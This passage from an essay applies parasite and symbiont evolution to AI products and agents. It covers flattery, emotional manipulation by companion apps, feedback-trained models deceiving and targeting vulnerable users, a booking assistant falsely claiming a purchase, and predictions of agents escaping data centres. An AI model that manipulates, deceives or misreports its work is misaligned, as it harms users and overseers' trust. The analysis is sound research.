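For users of AI, the milder phage is the more worrying case. A product that harms the bookkeeper a little each month may never be worth the trouble of replacing. It could last much longer, and do more harm in total, than one that ruins people in a few months, which will attract journalists, lawsuits and new laws.

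### Exit, portable data, audits and warnings

Several proposals would give users more power over AI products, and their effects on selection depend on which term of the model they change. Simple cancellation and refunds, for example, make it easier to leave. If they make all users more likely to leave, whether or not the product has harmed them, γ rises and so does the optimum. If instead each unit of harm drives away four times as many users as before, *c* becomes 4 and the optimum falls from 0.2 to 0.1. An exit right therefore works best when it helps people act on bad experiences, as a refund for a harmful error does, unlike a free trial that thousands of people start and forget.

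Portable data would let the bookkeeper take her records and settings to a competitor. Products could then win over other companies' customers, which increases *S*, the supply of available hosts, but that alone does not change the ranking of products in a settled market. Portability helps mainly by raising *s*, the number of new hosts that a product gains by being helpful, in the condition *vg* + *s* > *k*. A better assistant gains few users if switching to it is too difficult. But easy transfer could also encourage people to run several rival products at once on the same data, which would lower *r* and reward each product for taking more. It might also help a harmful symbiont spread, because a file that carries a man's chat history to a new company's model can carry the persona that was harming him, much as the spiral personas' private "spores" did.

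Independent audits inform people about quality they cannot judge themselves. They raise *s* when buyers choose products that did well, and they raise *D*, the share of cases that people notice, in Kennedy's factor (1 − *fD*). Audits could help most where users' own sanctions are weakest, as with tax advice or slow loss of skill. But a fixed test creates selection for passing that test, and the makers of the fastest-changing products would learn to pass it first. An audit that tracks how users fare over time is much harder to pass without helping them.

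Warnings lower β, the rate at which a product or a text gains new hosts. A general warning about AI lowers it for good and bad products alike. If each person uses only one product, the warning makes them all less common without changing which does best. If people use many, it could also make the products milder by persuading people to use fewer. If the average user kept two rival products instead of five, the formula *z** = 1 − *r* would put exploitation at 0.5 instead of 0.8. A warning that identifies a particular trick lowers β only for the products that use it, which selects against the trick directly. The paragraph that protected agents in the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues was a warning of this kind, because it described ideas that spread themselves. Someone who had read a similar warning might hesitate when a chatbot asked them to post its message on a forum, which would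 give an advantage to personas that never asked.

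## Manipulating the host instead of helping it

A symbiont needs things from its host, such as food, shelter or a way to reach the next host, and selection favours traits that secure them. Helping the host can work, because a thriving host often has more to give. But a symbiont can also change its host's behaviour, which biologists call host manipulation when the change serves the symbiont's survival or spread.

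### Ants that climb and rodents that lose their fear

The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* feeds inside an ant and then has to get its spores onto other ants. In a forest where researchers have watched this happen, the host ant lives in the canopy, rarely comes down, and keeps to well-defined trails when it does. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* describes 21 infected ants that instead walked alone on low plants, usually less than 50 centimetres above the soil. The researchers found them only between 9:30 a.m. and 12:45 p.m. An infected ant eventually bites into a plant and dies there. Within a few days, a stalk grows from its body and releases spores.

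The evidence that infection changes the ants' behaviour is very strong. The researchers confirmed every infection by dissecting the ant's head or by waiting for the fungus to emerge. It is less certain how much each change benefits the fungus. According to *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease*, biologists think the final bite helps the fungus develop and spread its spores, but they are still working out how the fungus controls the ant. Infected ants also convulse and communicate less with their nestmates, and some of this may just be a result of illness.

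*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, is a more disputed case. It can live in many animals but reproduces sexually only in cats, so it gains if a cat eats an infected rat. Infected rats approach the smell of cats, which healthy rats avoid. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) reports that infection does not change how rats respond to the smell of other predators or how they behave in tests of fear and anxiety. An effect this narrow looks like an adaptation for getting into cats.

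Experiments on mice suggest otherwise. *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* reports that infected mice were generally less anxious, explored more, and lost some of their aversion to predators of all kinds. The mice with the most parasite cysts changed the most, which suggests that brain inflammation causes the effect. But Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013) found in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion* that mice stayed unafraid of cat urine even after clearing most of the parasites. The two results are compatible if early inflammation does lasting damage.

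Rats and mice may differ. In both animals, the weakest step in the argument is the last one, that the loss of fear leads cats to eat more infected rodents. Tong, Pavey and colleagues (2021) call this only plausible in *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*. They also point out that the parasite can persist without cats, by passing from mother to young and from prey to predator.

A parasite can benefit from changing its host's behaviour whether the change is narrow or general. If infected mice lose their fear of all predators, some will be eaten by owls, in which the parasite cannot reproduce sexually, but selection can still favour the effect if enough are eaten by cats. Similarly, selection can favour chatbots that isolate people, whether the chatbots urge them to drop their friends or just take up time they would have spent with friends.

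### A bacterium that needs daughters

*Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of insects, depends on its hosts but can still harm them. A mother passes it to her young through her eggs, and such vertical transmission should favour helping the host. Yet according to *Winding paths to simplicity*, a review of insect symbionts, the strains found in insects and their relatives are mainly reproductive parasites. Some kill male offspring, some turn genetic males into females, and some cause females to reproduce without mating. Males cannot pass the bacterium on, so it loses nothing when they die, and it gains if their sisters then have more to eat.

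Other strains prevent many of an uninfected female's eggs from hatching if she mates with an infected male. An infected female can mate with any male without this loss. Biologists call the effect cytoplasmic incompatibility.

A simple calculation shows how this lets a harmful infection spread. Suppose that infected females lay 10 per cent fewer eggs than uninfected ones, that all their young inherit the bacterium, and that half the eggs die in a cross between an infected male and an uninfected female. If a share *x* of the males carry the infection, an uninfected female loses 0.5*x* of her young on average. The infection gains ground when

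0.5*x* > 0.1,

so when more than a fifth of the males carry it. If half of them do, infected females lose 10 per cent of their young and uninfected females lose 25 per cent. The bacterium spreads even though every female has fewer young than she would in a population without it.

An AI product could spread in a similar way by making life harder for people who don't use it. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant sent invoices in a format that only the same assistant could read easily. Her clients would have a reason to buy it even if it did their accounts slightly worse than they could themselves. That reason would be weak at first but become strong once many firms used the format.

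*Wolbachia* is also one of the best examples of a parasite that became helpful. In California, an infection that causes cytoplasmic incompatibility spread more than 700 kilometres north through the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* within a decade, even though it made females lay fewer eggs. *From Parasite to Mutualist* (Weeks, Turelli and colleagues, 2007) explains why theory predicts that such an infection will become more beneficial. Once almost every fly carries the bacterium, sabotage gains it little, and its variants compete mainly through the eggs of their own hosts. A variant whose hosts lay more eggs therefore replaces the others. This seems to have happened. *A Re-Examination of Wolbachia-Induced Cytoplasmic Incompatibility in California Drosophila simulans* (Carrington, Lipkowitz and colleagues, 2011) summarises the earlier finding as an apparent change over 15 years, after which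 infection made females lay more eggs.

The word "apparent" is the researchers' own, and some of the same people worked on both studies. Still, wild populations changed over a short time in the direction that theory predicted. Helpful variants can also spread when the host faces a severe threat. In *Drosophila Adaptation to Viral Infection through Defensive Symbiont Evolution*, Faria, Martins and colleagues (2016) selected fruit flies for surviving a virus. Particular *Wolbachia* variants took over completely, as expected if they protected their hosts better than the others did.

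However, symbionts inherited from the mother are not always mild. In *Mutualism Breakdown by Amplification of Wolbachia Genes*, Chrostek and Teixeira (2015) studied a variant of the bacterium Wolbachia that multiplies enormously inside fruit flies and shortens their lives. They traced the damage to extra copies of a region of eight genes. Bacteria with more copies multiplied more and killed the flies sooner. This may be another case of harm to the host that barely reduces the symbiont's spread, since a fly that dies after laying most of her eggs has already passed on the bacterium.

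### When help beats manipulation

An AI company has a limited amount of effort to spend on keeping its users. Suppose that one unit of effort, such as a month of engineering, raises the chance that a user stays for another year by 0.2 if it goes into helping him and by 0.3 if it goes into manipulating him. Let *p* be the chance that he detects the manipulation and *L* the loss when he does, measured in the same units. Help wins when

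0.2 > 0.3 − *pL*, or *pL* > 0.1.

If a user who notices merely becomes as likely to leave as before, *L* is 0.3, and helping is the better strategy only if more than a third of users notice. If each user who notices also puts off others, so that *L* is 1, helping is better when more than 10 per cent notice. *L* can be well above 1, because one user who tells a newspaper may drive away thousands of a company's customers. At *L* = 5, helping is better if more than 2 per cent notice.

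A company can often both help and manipulate its users, although the calculation assumes it has to choose. Manipulation may take no more effort than adding a sentence to a reply. A chatbot can comfort a lonely man for an hour and then make him feel guilty for going to bed. If manipulation takes no extra effort, the company gains from it whenever *pL* is below 0.3, even if it is also helping as much as it can. Users therefore have to be better at noticing manipulation, or react more strongly when they notice it, to keep a product free of it than to keep the product helpful on the whole.

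Each of the four numbers can change. The gain from helping shrinks once a product does its job well, since the bookkeeper has little use for a second correct set of accounts. It grows if she can tell good work from poor work. The gain from manipulation grows with the system's skill at persuasion and its knowledge of the user. Friends, journalists and independent tests raise the chance of detection, but a product can lower it by manipulating only the people least likely to complain. The loss on detection is large if a user can easily leave, and small if she has nowhere else to go or doesn't mind being manipulated.

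Better AI does not clearly favour either helping or manipulating. A system that understands its user well can give him better advice and can also find his weak points, so the gains from both may rise together. The formula compares only the difference between these gains with *pL*.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on AI's persuasive skill. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of these, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The participants did not know which kind they had.

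The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This did not clearly improve their results.

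The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it went from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

The results also suggest that people are poor at detecting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was linked about as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. *p* could therefore be very low for a product that keeps its users by misleading them, at least until events prove its claims false.

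In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence. But when the researchers asked for a new donation four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either. The effects on policy opinions also faded. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

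When the effects of persuasion fade, the persuader has to repeat it, and a chatbot that someone opens every night can do that. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this. Their participants also had no prior relationship with the AI, and the researchers had instructed it to persuade by giving information, which is not manipulation if the information is true. The study is strong evidence that AI can change what people think and do in the short term, but it does not show how much this ability would help a product keep its users.

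### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps offer characters for friendship, romance or emotional support and mostly earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these characters respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, exchange four messages with a character and say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each app and classified the replies by hand.

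On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the 1,000 replies used emotional manipulation. The characters complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something he would miss, or claimed they could not live without him. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

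We cannot tell from these figures where the behaviour came from. A company may have asked for it, users may have written clingy characters, or the underlying model may have learned from fiction how lovers behave at parting. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters, so users' choices may have favoured clinginess, but the researchers did not compare these characters with unpopular ones. Advertising does not explain the differences between apps, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements and had the two highest rates and the lowest of the five.

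De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Messages the user sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
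|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint worked best, keeping people for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a polite farewell. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them measurably more inclined to leave the app. In the formula, *p* was well above zero and *L* was close to zero. Pleading and grabbing drew much stronger reactions, so selection for retention should remove those tactics first and leave the subtle ones.

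Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics, but enjoyment did not explain any of them. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations. In about three-quarters of them, users repeated that they wanted to go, including one who told the pleading companion that it had been "more than enough". Many stayed only to be polite.

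Keeping users in a chat for another minute or two, however, doesn't show that they will subscribe for another year. The participants were paid and had met the companion only fifteen minutes earlier, and people who say they intend to stop using an app may not cancel it. A user who hears every night that there is one more thing to say may grow tired of it. To measure retention, a company would have to give some users the hint and others a plain goodbye for several months, then compare how many stayed and how they were sleeping.

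### Training on approval

A company can also select for manipulation unintentionally by training a model on users' ratings. In 2024, before there was much evidence from real products, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained it to produce more of the answers that users liked.

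Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage drug use by people who wanted encouragement. A booking assistant whose tool had failed learned to claim to have bought the ticket, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. Sometimes it asked whether the trip was a good idea given the weather. A chatbot that answered political questions came to agree with even the most extreme views.

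Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users easy to exploit, with hints in their background that they were gullible or overdependent. The model learned to encourage bad habits in those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. Such targeting makes detection much less likely. An inspector who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of the vulnerable ones. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

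The researchers designed the exploitable users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows how such ratings affect training, not how often real people give them. A real example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened another reward that had been limiting flattery. The users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. After the release, people posted absurd examples of its praise, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

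The episode fits the formula quite well. The flattery was so blatant, and reached so many people at once, that it was easy to detect and the loss that followed was large. A version that flattered only slightly more than its predecessor might have passed the same tests and remained in use.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how real users rate such conversations. The researchers, some of whom work for Anthropic, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone: giving them false beliefs about the world, making moral judgments for them, or taking over decisions that should reflect their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom tell from a single conversation what happened to the person afterwards.

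Only about 1 conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, usually because Claude confirmed what the user already believed. In some, it told users that they were prophets or that strangers were stalking them. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. There were also signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent, they seemed to have acted in ways that were not true to their own values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it.

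Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations where it was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so it did not arise merely because people rate personal chats more kindly than failed code.

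Users who appeared to have been harmed by adopting false beliefs still rated the conversations better than average, while those who appeared to have acted or judged against their own values rated them much worse. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify those cases. The high ratings are more informative. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that his colleagues are spying on him does not feel deceived, so he does not give the chatbot a low rating for deceiving him.

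This is fairly strong evidence that approval can favour conversations that put people at risk, but it does not show that the risk itself pleased them. Someone in distress may have given a thumbs up for real comfort in the same conversation. The researchers also did not know how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

### Benefits and corrections

Other evidence is more encouraging. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments by Costello and others in which conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. Presenting people with many claims can mislead them, but it can also inform them if the claims are true. In Hackenburg's experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than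 the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

These benefits are real, but they do not show that AI improves people's lives over longer periods. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and neither found a clear lasting benefit to wellbeing. In the second trial, people readily followed the AI's personal advice but were no better off. Failing to find a benefit is different from finding harm, and a wellbeing questionnaire may not capture what a person gains from having a letter written or a bill explained.

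Developers can also resist the incentive to seek users' approval. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update after complaints, despite the update's good ratings. The companion app Flourish lets people leave without pressuring them to stay, but a single app run by a public benefit corporation can't show that such restraint is profitable in a competitive market.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model guards against disempowering answers. AI companies often train such models to score a chatbot's answers in place of human raters. This one came from Anthropic, which had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The team wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and kept the answer with the highest score. If the preference model had favoured disempowering answers, as users apparently did, these should have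 become more common when there were more answers to choose from. Their share barely changed in either direction. Training for goals besides approval had apparently removed most of the pressure towards this kind of harm without creating pressure against it. The prompts were artificial, and the program that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

### Ratings now and outcomes later

An AI system can get more approval than another at first and still lead to worse outcomes for the same users later. Suppose there are two versions of a chatbot that advises people on quarrels with their partners. The agreeable version takes the user's side, and 80 per cent of users give it a thumbs up. The candid version asks what the partner might say, and 70 per cent give it a thumbs up. Three months later, 50 per cent of the agreeable version's users are glad they followed its advice, compared with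 65 per cent of the candid version's.

A company that selects only on ratings keeps the agreeable version. If it gives the later answers a weight of *w* and the ratings a weight of 1 − *w*, the agreeable version scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the candid one scores 0.7 − 0.05*w*. The candid version scores higher only when *w* is above 0.4, so a company that just added a small bonus for later outcomes to its existing training would still choose the agreeable version.

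The figures are invented, but the conflict is realistic. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people who had talked to a flattering AI became less willing to repair a quarrel. They propose that developers train preference models on long-term results and that chatbots check in with users periodically.

Later measurement works best against harms that people come to recognise. A user who sent a cruel message on a chatbot's advice will probably regret it within three months, so waiting makes the harm easier to detect. Waiting also discounts persuasion that soon wears off, as most of it did in Hackenburg's experiments. But a false belief can last, and someone who holds it may still be grateful to the chatbot a year later. To detect such harms, a company would need evidence other than the user's opinion, such as whether the bookkeeper's tax return passed inspection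 or whether the man who talked to his chatbot every night still had a job. This evidence is slow and expensive to collect, and many users would not want a chatbot company to have it.

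## AI agents that need people for money, accounts and signatures

A bookkeeper's AI assistant cannot open a bank account. When it pays a supplier, the money leaves her account, the bank has only her name on record, and she is responsible for any mistake. Some writers on AI risk would like the law to keep it that way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists restrictions on AI ownership of assets and participation in markets among the measures that might preserve human control of the economy.

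Under such a rule, an agent would need a human intermediary to hold the account, sign the lease and own whatever the agent earned. Without one, it could not pay for the computers it runs on. This dependence would not guarantee that agents treat their intermediaries well, because the rule does not determine how agents find, keep or replace them.

### What a ban on ownership selects for

In experiments, researchers made symbionts milder by stopping them from infecting new hosts. A ban on AI ownership would instead stop AI agents from operating without people, much as the tapeworm, a parasite, and *Buchnera*, a mutualist, cannot live without a host. The ban would remove agents that could have managed without people. Among the rest, it would favour those best at getting a person's signature, whether through useful work, pay, devotion or deceit.

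The result depends heavily on how long it takes to replace an intermediary. Suppose an agent works through one person at a time and spends what it earns on running more copies of itself. It makes *b* dollars a month while it has an intermediary, she stays for *T* months, and finding the next one takes *D* months, during which it earns nothing. Its average monthly income is then

*bT*/(*T* + *D*).

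A careful agent makes $1,000 a month and keeps each human intermediary for 40 months. A harsh one makes $1,500 a month by running up debts in the intermediary's name, and loses her after four months. If finding a replacement takes three days, the careful agent averages about $998 a month and the harsh one about $1,463. If it takes six months, the careful agent averages about $870 and the harsh one $600. Their average earnings are equal when the search takes about ten weeks.

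In the R0 formula, by contrast, a shortage of hosts did not change the level of harm that was best for the parasite. The results differ because this agent has only one host at a time and loses income between hosts, whereas a parasite can spread from many hosts at once. An agent whose copies worked through hundreds of people at the same time would be more like the parasite, and a shortage of intermediaries would restrain it less.

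A ban would also leave the agent unable to sue an intermediary who kept its money. Suppose the account holds $10,000 and she receives $500 a month for an arrangement she expects to last another year. She would earn $6,000 by staying, so she would do better to take the balance. The agent could raise her pay to $1,000 a month, so that she would earn $12,000 by staying. It could also look for someone who would not think of taking the money, such as a man who believes that the agent is a conscious being in his care and who might work for nothing. A rule meant to keep people in charge could therefore favour agents that inspire devotion over agents that pay fairly, at least where large sums are involved.

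A weaker rule would let the agent handle money but require a person to approve each payment. That would work well for a few large purchases. But a bookkeeper who had to approve 200 payments a day would soon stop reading the requests, and selection would favour agents whose requests looked routine.

People would also try to get round any such rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentive to grow with the value that a restriction sacrifices, and they see limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps. A country that kept its limits could also fall behind one that dropped them. The agents might resist the limits too. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI agents with goals of their own will seek more autonomy, by escaping from the data centre or persuading people to grant them rights, such as to own property and make contracts.

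### Five kinds of intermediary

The entries in this table are predictions from the theory. A principal is the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts.

| Intermediary | Length of tie | Ease of replacement | Share of gains | Ability to detect harm | Predicted direction of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer or long-term principal | Years | Hard | Nearly all | Good for visible work, poor for slow harm | Towards useful work, with flattery where results are hard to check |
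| Business partner who shares proceeds | Months to years | Fairly hard | An agreed part | Good for money, poor for legal risk | Towards joint profit, whoever else pays for it |
| Paid gig worker | Minutes to days | Easy where many people want work | A fixed fee | Good for unpaid wages, poor for the purpose of the job | Towards the lowest pay and least care that still attract workers |
| Devoted follower | Months to years | Hard, but easier for an agent with an audience | Little or no money | Poor | Towards deeper devotion |
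| Deceived account holder | Until discovery | Easy if one trick works on many people | None | Almost none until a bank or tax office calls | Towards concealment and fast use of the account |

The employer is safer than the devoted follower because she receives most of what the agent produces and can see much of its work, though both relationships can last for years. She can also usually replace the agent more easily than it can replace her, so she can sanction it as legumes sanction bacteria that fix little nitrogen.

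A gig worker has almost no shared future with the agent. He can still benefit from the job, because he knows the fee in advance and can refuse the job. Information about how the agent treated other workers protects him. If everyone can see that the agent failed to pay the last three, it will struggle to find a fourth, but it loses very little by cheating if it can return under a new name.

People can also move from one row to another. A partner who stops reading the accounts is closer to being a deceived account holder. An employer who grows attached to her agent may keep it after its work has declined. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, one reader compares spiral personas to fraudulent gurus, whose followers serve the leader's interests and give up things they had wanted for themselves. The same reader expects systems trained for engagement to learn fairly easily to steer susceptible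 users towards vague spiritual talk, but thinks they can't yet reliably make users more susceptible over many months. An agent that could do this could turn a critical employer into an uncritical follower.

### Truth Terminal and its keeper

The best-known agent with a human keeper is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became rich on paper in 2024. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, made it from one of Meta's Llama models, and his choice of training data shaped its initial character. According to *Truth Terminal*, a forum post that reconstructs the events, he used about 500 of the most bizarre conversations from an experiment in which chatbots talked to each other, along with a paper he had written about them.

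Walker (2025) reports in *An AI became a crypto millionaire* that the bot began posting on X in June 2024. A month later it told the investor Marc Andreessen that it needed money for hardware, technical support and a "stipend" for Ayrey, and Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October, an anonymous account posted a link to a new memecoin (a joke cryptocurrency) based on one of the bot's favourite themes. Ayrey asked the bot several times whether it endorsed the coin, found that nearly all its answers were favourable, and approved the post. Traders then sent large amounts of the coin to Ayrey and the bot, as they often do with public figures whose promotion might raise a coin's price. Within about a month, the coin's total market value exceeded $1 billion, and it later settled at around $80 million.

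The bot could do much less than the press's phrase "AI millionaire" suggests. It wrote the posts, and it could browse the web and open applications through a program of Ayrey's, but it could not post without him. He chose among several candidate replies, trying to pick the one that best matched the bot's intent, and steered it away from anything truly dangerous. IQ.wiki's encyclopedia entry *Truth Terminal* adds that the bot could not create or trade tokens, and that Ayrey managed its wallet. In October 2024, when the wallet held nearly half a million dollars, the Daily Dot was already sceptical and pointed out that the money came from donations by memecoin traders.

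Even the size of the fortune is uncertain. Walker gives two figures for its peak, $50 million and $66 million. CryptoRank valued the holdings at $43 million, spread over more than 500 tokens, and noted that selling them quickly would have destroyed nearly all of their value.

Ayrey gained money, fame and a staff, and traders who sold early also made money. But hackers took over his personal X account to promote their own coin, and it took him three days to get it back. Investors accused him of fraud. CryptoRank reported that he also found he was legally responsible for the bot's wallet and intellectual property.

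In early 2025, Ayrey set up the Truth Collective, a planned non-profit that would own the bot's wallets and other property until AIs could legally own property. CryptoRank reported that the foundation could hire a team and buy computer chips for the bot. CoinGape described a council of people Ayrey called highly ethical, who would serve as the bot's agents and advocates. Jakobson reported in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin, privately on the condition that the buyer hold them responsibly.

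Of the roles in the table, Ayrey best fits the business partner, though he is also something of a follower. The bot's request for a stipend looks like an agent sharing its gains so that its keeper will stay. But Walker also reports that the bot's training included Ayrey's conversations with another chatbot, which he had used as a diary, so the request may reflect his concerns more than any strategy. The foundation would make the bot less dependent on Ayrey in particular, because a council can outlive any of its members.

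This case involves one bot, one keeper and a great deal of luck, so it isn't evidence that selection favours bots that look after their keepers. Selection did act on the bot's posts, since Ayrey chose among them and the audience rewarded some more than others. He described the bot as a badly behaved dog and said it was "walking me in a sense" once people began to give it money. To find selection among bots, researchers would need to follow many that treat their keepers differently and record which ones other people copied.

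### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks that software cannot do, such as making deliveries, taking photographs or attending an event. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, workers list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job. An agent can post a task, pick a worker and pay them. The two founders wrote the site in a day and a half with AI's help.

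It is unclear how easily an agent could replace a worker on the site, because the figures conflict. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reported that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people and had 70 agents connected to it, or about 1,000 people per agent. But researchers found only 83 visible profiles, little more than one per agent. One job, collecting a parcel for $40, drew 30 applicants but was still not done, so an agent could evidently find applicants quickly but had more trouble finding someone who would finish the job.

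The first workers earned little. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. By the summer the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), but some people, including that article's writer, signed up out of curiosity, so the figure is weak evidence of how many earn a living there. The company's description on the website of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, mentions live projects, including data collection for AI and robotics firms and a laundromat that an AI manages. The company presents these as ways to learn how agents hire, spend money and recover from failures.

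The case fits the gig worker's row in that the tie is short and the fee is fixed, but it does not test the prediction about selection. Nobody has shown whether agents that pay badly leave more or fewer copies than agents that pay well. The site may matter more than the agents' conduct, because the company decides whether to let workers see an agent's record and whether to hold the fee before the work starts.

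JURIST notes that an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer. This owner, whose money the agent spends, is then a second intermediary besides the hired worker. The bookkeeper whose assistant pays suppliers from her account is in the same position. The agent may choose the steps and the timing, but the owner sets the task, supplies the account, keeps the profit and bears the losses, so he belongs in the table's first row. CryptoRank similarly notes that people control the wallets of agents that trade in memecoins.

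Owners keep agents that make money and drop those that lose it, a form of selection like domestication. This should favour agents that serve their owners in ways the owners can measure. But commercial success stories would look the same even if agents left many owners in debt, because owners who fail seldom publish their accounts. A fair test would follow everyone who gave an agent access to their money in a given month, and compare their balances and legal troubles a year later with the number of copies each agent had gained.

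### When both partners gain and others lose

An agent can be very good for its intermediary while the two of them harm everyone else. Biology has many such partnerships. *Heterorhabditis*, a tiny soil worm, carries the bacterium *Photorhabdus* in its gut. The worm enters an insect larva and releases the bacteria into the larva's blood. The bacteria kill the larva, usually within about two days, and the worm and its young feed on the bacteria and the insect's remains. When the food runs out, the young carry the bacteria to another larva.

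The bacterium *Photorhabdus* is an excellent mutualist for its host worm. The two have a long association, and the bacterium prospers only when the worm does. This is worse for the insects they kill, because each partner becomes a better killer by helping the other. The harm that *Wolbachia* does to uninfected females is a milder example of the same problem.

The condition for helping, *vg* > *k*, has no term for anyone outside the partnership. Suppose an agent persuades 1,000 strangers to put $120 each into a worthless scheme, loses $20,000 in fees, and splits the remaining $100,000 equally with its intermediary. The intermediary is $50,000 better off, so she will recommend the agent to her friends and resist attempts to shut it down. By every measure of her wellbeing, the agent would appear beneficial.

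Memecoins come uncomfortably close to this example. Rabbit, in *What Is Fartcoin?*, a guide on a trading company's website, reports that the coin's total value rose above $2 billion and then fell by 92 per cent. Someone who bought $1,000 worth at the peak would have had $80 left. The total loss was much smaller than the fall in market value because most holders had paid far less than the peak price. Many buyers also knew they were gambling, and it would be unfair to blame one bot for a speculative market that people created and joined. Still, the bot's keeper did well while some of the people who traded on its jokes lost money, and a study that measured only how Truth Terminal treated Ayrey would miss those losses.

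Kevin Munger, a political scientist whom Walker interviewed, thinks the project points towards using such tools "to convince people to send their owners money". The agent would be loyal and please its owner, but it would harm strangers. Closer ties between agents and intermediaries would not prevent this and could make it more efficient.

### When people are no longer needed

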